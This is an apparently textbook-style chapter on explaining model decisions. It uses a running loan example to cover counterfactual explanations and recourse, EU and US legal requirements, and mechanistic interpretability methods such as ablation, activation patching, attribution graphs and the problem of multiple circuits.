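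A language model's training data may state the same fact in dozens of wordings. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents stated each one. They measured the share of those documents that each attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for a method called TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian differently.

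They trace part of the failure to the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − p, so the gradient almost vanishes when p is close to 1, even if the word states the fact. The methods also average over every word in a document, most of which are irrelevant. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

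However, a low score for each of fifty documents can be correct. If removing any one of them would leave the model's answer unchanged, each document's leave-one-out score should be close to zero. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each document could therefore do badly on this test, which rewards finding all the documents that state a fact. Someone deciding whether to delete one document needs the leave-one-out score, but tracing where the model learned the fact requires the whole set of documents.

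## Telling a person what would have changed the decision

When the baseline had the same income as our applicant, income got a Shapley value of 0. Yet a higher income was the simplest way to get the loan, since 35 would have been enough. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the applicant this information. It is a statement of how a change in the inputs would have changed a model's decision, such as clerk C's "With an income of 35, you would have got the loan."

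Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organizations tell people what would have changed each automated decision, whether or not it was favorable. These explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result. A lender, for example, can give such an explanation without revealing how its model works, and the applicant doesn't have to follow a calculation with millions of numbers.

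### Searching for the smallest change

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the inputs. If x is the applicant's form, f is the model and y′ is the desired output, they look for the form x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and d is the distance between the two forms. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. For the loan, we can let f be the score and y′ be 25, because the yes-or-no decision has no gradient for the search to follow.

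They suggest this measure of distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The *median absolute deviation*, MADₖ, measures how much people differ on input k. It is the median distance between people's values and the median value. A change to an input counts for less if people differ a lot on that input. The formula adds absolute differences instead of squared ones because the resulting answers tend to change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to explain.

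Neither lower debt nor a clean payment record would be enough on its own, but several other changes would bring our applicant's score to exactly 25. The table gives their distances for two groups of customers. The MADs for income, debt and missed payments are 10, 5 and 1 in the first group and 2, 10 and 1 in the second.

| New entries | Score | Distance, first group | Distance, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
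| Income 35 | 35 − 10 = 25 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Income 33, debt 18 | 33 − 8 = 25 | 3/10 + 2/5 = 0.7 | 3/2 + 2/10 = 1.7 |
| Debt 15, no missed payments | 30 − 5 = 25 | 5/5 + 1/1 = 2 | 5/10 + 1/1 = 1.5 |

For the same form and model, the applicant hears about income if the bank uses the first group to measure distance, and about the debt and the missed payment if it uses the second. The formula also fails when more than half of the customers have missed no payments, which is likely at most banks. The MAD for missed payments is then zero, so someone has to choose another number to divide by.

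The search can also return forms that nobody could submit. In the second group, if the software lets the number of missed payments take any value, the nearest successful form has a debt of 15 and 0.625 missed payments. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. When they measured distance by squared differences, the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. After they restricted race to those two values, the search returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

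With the MAD measure and the same restriction, the earlier grades did not change. Only the exam score changed for three students, but race changed as well for the two black students. One of them would have learned that the prediction would have been average if they had been white and scored 33.5 on the exam. This answer shows that the model's prediction for this student depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, an answer that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

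### Who chooses among the answers

The search can find different answers when it starts from different random forms, and Wachter and colleagues suggest using these answers to give people several varied explanations. The nearest answer may not be the most useful, for example if it requires a change the person cannot make. Even with several explanations, the lender or its software supplier normally chooses the distance measure, which inputs may change and how many answers to give.

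Wachter and colleagues call the nearest successful form the "closest possible world", which resembles Lewis's language, but they use closeness for a different purpose. Lewis starts from the changed income and asks what the bank does in the closest worlds, so closeness determines whether the conditional is true. The search starts from the approval and finds the nearest form that leads to it. Anyone with access to the model can check the resulting conditional by running the model, so closeness only determines which true conditional the applicant is told.

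Lewis's own ranking of worlds would not help with the search. In the closest world where the bank approves this applicant, the past matches ours until a small, late miracle, such as a digit flipping in the bank's computer, so the applicant's income is still 30. Reasoning from the approval back to a higher income is the backtracking that Lewis excluded. The explanation can still be correct, because it tells the applicant how the decision depends on income. Wachter and colleagues compare their approach to Pearl's method of changing one variable at a time, which seems a better fit than Lewis's miracles.

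### Whether the answers identify causes

A lender that says "because your income was 30" implies that income caused the refusal. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, uses Woodward's definition of a direct cause to test whether such claims are justified. He prefers this definition to Lewis's theory because he thinks philosophers generally agree that counterfactual dependence, even with Lewis's restrictions, is not sufficient for causation.

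Under Baron's test, an input is a cause of the refusal if changing it alone could have led to approval. If the decision changes only when several inputs change together, Baron treats the group as a single variable and calls each member part of a cause.

He concludes that a counterfactual explanation always identifies at least one real cause, because it describes a change to one or more inputs that would reverse the decision. But a search for the nearest changes can miss other causes. He imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that a bank turned him down because of his race. A dishonest bank could define distance so that changing race always counts as further away than changing income, savings or debt. The search would then leave race out even if the model used it. An honest bank could get the same result by setting the software to return only changes that people can make.

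For our applicant, a complete list of causes would include income on its own, and the debt and the missed payment as parts of a second cause. The explanation "An income of 35 would have been enough" includes only income.

Baron's definition needs a small repair, because it counts some irrelevant features as parts of causes. If we raise the income to 35 and also change the form number, the bank grants the loan. By Baron's wording, the form number is then part of a cause because it belongs to a group that is a cause, even though it is not one on its own. We can exclude it by requiring that no smaller group would have been enough to change the decision. The search for the nearest form already excludes it, because changing the form number would add distance without affecting the decision. The preference for small changes therefore keeps out irrelevant features, though it also makes the search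 miss causes.

Even the complete list would not settle which entry actually caused the refusal, since it would be the same for both lenders' models.

Baron recommends giving people a list of all the causes, to help them contest a decision, and a list of changes they could realistically make, to help them plan. The list of causes could be very long, so he suggests a searchable database. Producing it could also take a great deal of computation, because a model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups of inputs to check, each with many possible values. Baron accepts that it is still an open question whether his proposal is feasible.

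### A rule instead of a single change

In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) doubts that a counterfactual explains much by itself. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. The window would have survived if the ball had been slower, and also if the earth had been much more massive. The second statement is puzzling until someone adds that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. Buijsman thinks the first statement seems explanatory only because we ourselves supply the rule that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed.

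A person who is told what would have changed a trained model's output may infer the wrong rule for how the model decides, or no rule at all. One image classifier labeled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. This counterfactual is true and the change is small, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to yellow objects, mostly yellow pictures or something else.

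Buijsman therefore follows Woodward in requiring a generalization. For a model, this is a rule that gives approximately the right output for the actual input and for at least one other input with a different output. A program called LORE narrowly fails this test. In Buijsman's example, LORE gives a rule for refusing a 25-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car, and separately states that an income above 900 would lead to approval. No single rule covers both cases, so the clerk cannot tell what would happen at 850.

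The loan explanation needs only a small change to pass. "With your debt and one missed payment, you need an income of at least 35" covers the actual refusal and every other income the applicant might have had. The new version reveals little more about the lender's model than the original did.

Among explanations that pass, Buijsman prefers those with broader and more accurate rules. By this standard, clerk D's rule is better than the rule about income because it also covers changes in debt and missed payments. He also prefers abstract variables, such as "mostly yellow" rather than a list of pixels, as long as they do not introduce possibilities irrelevant to the case.

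More controversially, he counts a rule as broader if it covers several models. For example, an image classifier learned to recognize tench, a kind of fish, by detecting fingers, because its training pictures usually showed people holding the fish. The general rule is that models learn irrelevant features that happen to occur with the right answer in their training data. The same rule could explain why a hiring system rejects women who apply for engineering jobs.

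Buijsman builds on the account of Hitchcock and Woodward, who deny that an explanation becomes deeper by applying to more kinds of objects. Buijsman's best argument is that a rule about many models also shows how *this* model would have turned out with different training data. If the developers had included pictures of tench without fingers, the classifier might have learned to recognize the fish. This argument justifies including versions of the same model trained on other data, but not unrelated models. Buijsman leaves open which models are relevant.

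### From explanation to recourse

"With an income of 35, you would have got the loan" may mislead an applicant who takes it as advice. *Recourse* is what a person could do to get a different decision, and it depends on how the inputs affect each other in that person's life. Suppose each extra unit of income brings our applicant half a unit of debt, perhaps because a better-paid job requires a car. With an income of 35, the debt would be 12.5 and the score 35 − 12.5 = 22.5, so the bank would refuse again.

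Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, treat an action as an intervention on the person's circumstances and not on the form. They look for the cheapest set of actions that would lead the model to approve the person, once the effects on the other inputs are included. This requires a causal model of those circumstances. For our applicant, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use the actual data to find the part of the debt that does not depend on income. If debt = 0.5 × income + u, then u = 20 − 15 = 5.
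2. Replace the equation for whatever the applicant changes. Here we set income to 40.
3. Calculate the rest. The debt is 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 25, and the score is 40 − 15 = 25.

The bank grants the loan, and no lower income would have been enough on its own. The applicant could still succeed with an income of 35 by keeping the debt at 20, but that would be a second action requiring its own effort.

Recourse can also be easier when changing one input improves another. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. If only one input changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if savings rise by 30 percent of any increase in salary, a salary of $85,000 also raises savings to $28,000, which brings the total to $225,000.

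They prove that changing the recommended inputs generally has the predicted result only if those inputs do not affect any others. They then used German credit data to compare their method with advice taken directly from the nearest counterfactual. For one 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Under their method, he could wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 people whom the model had classed as risky, the nearest counterfactual required on average 39 percent more total change than their method with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. Total change is the sum of the changes to the inputs, each as a share of that input's range.

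Karimi and colleagues also prove that, given a correct causal model, their method can never require more effort than the older advice, so only the size of the difference is informative. That size depends on equations they estimated from the data. If those equations are wrong, an applicant could follow their advice and still fail.

Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models, partly because such models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also wanted people to be able to check their own data for mistakes. If the bank recorded our applicant's income as 30 when it was really 35, correcting the form would not increase the debt, and 35 would be the right answer. The simple method therefore suits a person checking a form, but planning for next year requires the causal model.

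Explanation and recourse differ in other ways too. A missed payment may belong in the explanation of a refusal even though the person cannot undo it. A person can change other inputs, such as a credit score, only indirectly, through other actions. And if the bank retrains its model next month, it will still be true that 35 would have been enough for the original decision, but earning 35 may no longer be enough for a new one.

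### What people learn from such explanations

Experiments give only modest support to counterfactual explanations. Buijsman cites a 2009 study in which Brian Lim and colleagues found that people predicted a system's behavior best when they saw the rules that led to its output, or the rules that explained why it had not produced another one. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations for a system that recommended insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision were no better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice.

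Buijsman takes these results as evidence that people need rules, and suggests that van der Waa's rules failed to improve predictions because each covered only one decision. But one of those rules was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. This is a counterfactual explanation that gives a range instead of a single value. The experiment therefore counts more against showing people pairs of cases than against telling them what would have changed the decision.

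Van der Waa and colleagues also found that both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade participants to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and that neither helped them make better decisions.

According to Baron, other studies have found that people are more satisfied with explanations they can act on, and that they tend to think of typical cases rather than the smallest possible change. But he warns that people can feel they understand a decision when they do not. None of these experiments tested whether people who were turned down for a loan were more likely to get one later.

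### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this required only a general overview of the system. They found no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision, because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital.

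The EU Court of Justice took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract would have cost her €10 a month, and her credit score was good. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

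The Court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This rules out clerk A's printout, which ranked first by Salmon's 1984 standard. The Court added that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This would answer a what-if question in Woodward's sense. A single counterfactual might satisfy the Court's wording, but "to what extent" fits a rule better, such as the income our applicant would have needed at each level of debt.

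Someone who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know whether the explanation has left out a cause. The judgment partly meets this need. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. Alex could then find out whether the bank used his race, even if every counterfactual it gave him was about income. Where a trade secret might be at stake, the company has to take the matter to a regulator or a court, which then balances the company's interests against the customer's.

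Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives a philosophical defense of simplified explanations like those the Court accepts. He argues that an explanation in terms of ordinary reasons, even an incomplete one, often lets people judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it allows them to track how the system behaves. A single counterfactual may not meet this condition, since it describes the system's behavior for only one other input.

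Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. This right applies even if a human makes the final decision, but only where EU law does not already provide it. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This requirement is closest to Lewis's account because it calls for selected information about the causal history, including what people did. If a bank clerk could have overruled the model, a counterfactual about the applicant's income would omit that.

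Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for lending. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but the right it grants depends on that classification, so the right would have little practical effect until those rules applied.

The United States requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. On Lewis's account, a list of such factors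 can be an explanation, because it gives some information about the decision's causal history, but it does not meet Woodward's threshold, because the applicant cannot use it to work out what would have changed the decision.

One way the commentary suggests to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is a feature score with a baseline, and it assumes that the model adds up separate points for each factor. Our loan model doesn't fit that assumption, because its penalty for missed payments also depends on the debt. But suppose our two lenders treat the two penalties as points, and that applicants who just pass usually have small penalties of both kinds. Each lender would then name the actual cause of its refusal. The first would name the debt, because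 it took off 10 points for debt and none for the missed payment. The second would name the missed payment, because it took off 8 points for that and only 2 for debt.

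## Explaining an output by the model's internal parts

Someone has to look at a, b and c to find out that the debt caused the first lender's refusal and the missed payment caused the second's. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that studies trained networks this way. Its researchers look for the internal parts that produce a certain behavior, and they call those parts and the connections between them a *circuit*.

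### Changing one part and running the model again

An *ablation* removes or neutralizes one part of a model. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again on the same input with one activation overwritten, and compares the outputs. If they differ, the original output depended on that activation. The researcher can thus use an experiment, rather than a ranking of possible worlds, to answer Lewis's question of what would have happened without a certain event.

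In *activation patching*, the new value comes from a run on a different input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager", which a language model should continue with "is" rather than "are". The researcher runs the model on "The managers", records the activation of one part, and inserts it while the model processes "The manager". The researcher then measures how far the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are". This is the same operation as the interchange test for causal abstraction, but it doesn't require the researcher to propose an algorithm first.

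The table applies both methods to our applicant. The patched values come from an approved applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and no missed payments, for whom a and c were both 2.

| Change to our applicant's run | a | c | b | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 22 | refuse |
| Set c to 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | grant |
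| Set b to 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| Set a and b to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | grant |
| Patch a | 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 | refuse |
| Patch c | 10 | 2 | 0 | 28 | grant |

The refusal depended on c but not on a, because b makes up most of the penalty when a falls. Setting b to 0 has no effect in the normal run, where b is already 0, but it changes the decision when a is removed.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero is an arbitrary choice, so researchers often use the part's average activation over many inputs instead. But the average can be unrealistic too. If two activations always lie on a circle and are spread evenly around it, their average is the center, which the network never reaches. Like the baseline of a Shapley value, the replacement value determines what we compare the actual run with.

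With a single patch, researchers can answer one what-if question about one output. They can test for invariance in Woodward's sense by repeating the patch over many pairs of inputs and checking whether the effect stays the same.

### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, which copy information from some positions in the text to others. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next word, and the researchers subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the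 higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

They found the circuit with a version of patching that changes only one route out of a head:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Mary and John.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer.
3. Run the first sentence again, but along the chosen route, send what the head produced in the second run. Other heads along the way keep their original values.
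4. Measure how much the logit difference changes, and average over many sentences.

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that directly affect the output, then for the heads that influence those, and so on backwards. They found 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass on this information, mainly as the position of the repeated name, which keeps a last group, the three *name movers*, from copying "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

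When the researchers set the heads outside the circuit to their averages, the logit difference stayed at 87 percent of its normal value. They call this test "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so a circuit could pass by reaching the same answers in a different way. They got better evidence by predicting mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 percent to 23.4 percent, while an extra "John" had no such effect. This answers a what-if question about inputs they had not used to find the circuit. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the heads process them.

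### Parts that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had started copying instead. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had done different things, such as copying both names equally.

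This is very close to preemption. The model's answer hardly depends on the name movers, although they normally supply it. Lewis's solution for Suzy and Billy seems to work here too, at least for backups in later layers. Each head adds its result to a running total that later layers read. If someone erased the name movers' contribution after the backups had finished their calculations, nothing could replace it. The answer therefore depends on that late contribution, which depends on the name movers. Patching only the direct path from a name mover to the output roughly measures this dependence.

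In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured how much this changed the logit of the model's preferred answer, both when all later parts recomputed their activations (the *total effect*) and when every other part kept its value from the original prompt (the *direct effect*).

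For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though the removal could also disrupt later layers. After the researchers removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The loan model compensates in a similar way. Setting a to 0 raises the score by 2 points, but if we also hold b at its actual value of 0, the score rises by 10, so b makes up 80 percent of the lost penalty.

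McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for an answer is the original layer or the parts that compensate for its loss, and they suggest that theories of actual causation might help. By Woodward's test, the original layer was a cause of the answer's high logit in the intact network, because the test holds the variables off the chosen path at their actual values, as measuring the direct effect does. A later layer's extra contribution is a cause only in the damaged network. Early layers work almost entirely through later ones and have almost no direct effect, so the direct effect alone is not a sufficient test. For those layers, we have to hold fixed only the parts that are off the path we are testing.

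Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches parts off. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model had been trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary training text. They found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. The repair comes partly from a final step that rescales the network's activations. If removing a head makes the total smaller, this step can enlarge the contributions of the remaining parts. In that case no backup takes over the head's function, so self-repair is not always preemption.

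### What single ablations miss

Most searches for circuits remove or patch one part at a time. Mueller argues that such searches make predictable mistakes because they rely on simple counterfactual dependence. If two parts are active and either alone would be enough to produce the output, removing one changes little and the search misses both. Suppose one part responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and each is enough to make the model predict a country's name. On texts that contain both kinds of term, removing either part alone would change the prediction little.

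Mueller says that in cases of preemption, a search would find the main cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup does not fully compensate for removing the main cause. In the loan model, removing *a* does not change the decision, so a search that looked only at decisions would miss both *a* and *b*.

Dependence also isn't transitive. The loan decision depends on c, and c depends on a, but the decision does not depend on a. A circuit that includes only parts with an effect on the final output would contain c but omit a, even though c depends on a. Mueller found a real example in a small language model, Pythia 70M. Earlier researchers had looked for the *features*, or interpretable patterns of activation, that the model uses to continue numbered lists. They found one that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led to it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring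 effects on this feature instead of on the output. The feature depended on features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The search also found features for a citation format, which may reflect the sample texts more than how the model continues a sequence.

Several remedies are available:

- Researchers can remove the parts they have already found and search again, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backups.
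- They can remove parts in groups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs but more than 10⁴³ possible groups, so in practice they have to build groups up one part at a time.
- They can activate a part that was inactive. If we set b to 8 for someone with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and no missed payments, the score falls from 30 to 22 and an approval becomes a refusal.
- They can use more varied texts, on which parts with similar effects are more likely to come apart.

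These remedies find more of the parts that *can* affect an output, but some of those parts may not have affected it. Activating b shows that b can cause a refusal, but b did not cause the one our applicant received.

Mueller accepts that the problem may be smaller than the philosophical examples suggest. As of 2024, nobody had shown that two simultaneous causes in a large language model fully mask each other. The effects of different parts usually add together, so removing one part still changes the output somewhat. Mueller also considers Salmon's theory as an alternative but cannot say what the conserved quantity in a modern language model would be. Counterfactuals are easy to test in a network, unlike in most sciences, so Mueller recommends keeping them and interpreting the results more carefully.

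### Tracing one answer through a model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a language model reaches a single output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the result an *attribution graph*. They build it in six steps:

1. They train a *replacement model*. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers train a new set of units to reproduce the outputs of some of the original layers. Only a few of these units, which they also call features, are active at a time. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
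2. They fit the replacement to one prompt. They add error terms so that its activations match those of the original run, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head takes from each position.
3. They calculate the strength of each connection from a source feature s to a target feature t as Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ, the activation of s times the weight between them. The strengths of all connections into t add up to the number that determines its activation.
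4. They remove the features and connections that contribute least. By default this leaves about a tenth of the items in the graph, which still account for about 80 percent of the behavior that the full graph explained.
5. They label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. They suppress or activate some of these groups in the *original* model and check whether the results agree with the graph.

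The graph resembles Salmon's trace because it follows one run from input to output, but it avoids his problem with the chalk mark. In a graph of our applicant's run, income would contribute 30 to the score and c would contribute −10. The form number would contribute 0 because its weight is zero, so the fourth step would remove it. But the graph would also leave out b, because b was inactive. It would show that the debt caused the refusal, but not that a smaller debt would have made no difference.

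In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path that skips the Texas features also contributes. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. They then identified features for California by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though places that were not US states needed stronger activation. These swaps support the graph better than suppression alone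 because they test several values of one intermediate variable, as Woodward's account recommends.

The method has serious limits. The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model matched the original's next-word prediction on only half of the test prompts. The error terms make the two models' activations match on the run being studied, but they do not guarantee that the models would react to changes in the same way. Some of the checks in the sixth step succeed automatically because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a certain layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual answers.

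Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why information moved from one word to another. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, probably because it acted through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to also explain attention patterns.

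Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are a biased sample of successes. In a summary of the work, Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The results show that a model can use intermediate steps such as Texas, but in 2025 the method could not reliably explain whatever output a person asked about.

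### Many circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logical operations, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

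The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

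These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But a real conflict can arise even in the loan model. If we keep a and c and set b to 0, the score is 20 and the bank refuses our applicant. If we instead keep b and set a and c to 0, then b is 8, the score is 22, and the bank refuses again. Both circuits reproduce the decision, but the refusal results from the debt in one and from the missed payment in the other.

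We can reject the second circuit because b was 0 in the actual run. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, because a completely different explanation might use only one more unit. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps us predict and control the network. This view may satisfy an engineer who wants to change the model's behavior, but our applicant still would not know which of the two circuits describes the refusal.

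Their networks are tiny, and the results may not carry over to large language models. The researchers reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### What makes an internal explanation valid

Published research contains a conflict of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 gave two apparently valid explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task, but the mechanisms they describe are incompatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs general criteria for choosing between explanations. They first define a valid explanation by four conditions:

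- It is about the network itself, and not, for example, about the procedure that picks words from its outputs.
- It refers to real entities within the network. They call this "ontic", citing Salmon.
- It identifies a "step by step continuous causal chain" from cause to effect, for which they cite both Salmon and Woodward.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

The third condition combines Salmon's account, which requires a continuous chain, with Woodward's, which does not. Clerk D's rule for granting loans, which ranked first by Woodward's standard, fails this condition because it has no intermediate steps. The definition therefore follows Salmon more than Woodward, and it has the same problem with relevance as Salmon's account. It suits researchers who want to know how a network works, but it would exclude some of the answers most useful to a loan applicant.

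The condition about real entities is also hard to apply. Features in an attribution graph belong to the replacement model, so researchers have to show that they correspond to something in the original model. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to infer from their effects.

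The companion paper separates two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is *behaviorally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Requiring explanatory faithfulness is an improvement because it excludes the loan circuit that gives b a value of 8. But checking for a match requires a map from the explanation's variables to the activations, and with a flexible enough map almost any algorithm can match.

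To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect *explanatory virtues*, which they think make an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones are:

- accuracy, or how probable the explanation makes the data that researchers used to develop it
- fruitfulness, or how probable it makes new data
- simplicity, which they measure by the number of entities, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that produces it
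- unification, or how well it connects separate observations, beyond predicting each one alone
- being hard to vary, which means that no small edit would improve the balance of accuracy against complexity
- lawfulness, or whether it appeals to general principles about networks.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for this choice. They judge circuit explanations to be accurate and testable but weak on unification and lawfulness, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. They rate *compact proofs* higher. These use an explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher minimum, but nobody yet knows how to make this work for much larger models.

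The list is useful, but it cannot replace experiments on the parts. If the data include only application forms and decisions, our two lenders' equations are equally accurate, fruitful and simple. If the data also include the results of overwriting b and c, fruitfulness comes close to Woodward's invariance. Unification is closer to Kitcher's theory, and Hitchcock and Woodward would deny that it makes an explanation of one output deeper. It may still be evidence that the explanation is true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't need it to be more than that.

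### Stating the intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They ask researchers to name the quantity they want to know, the interventions that define it, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot exclude. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions are whether an activation correlates with refusal, whether changing it changes how often the model refuses, and whether changing it would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered.

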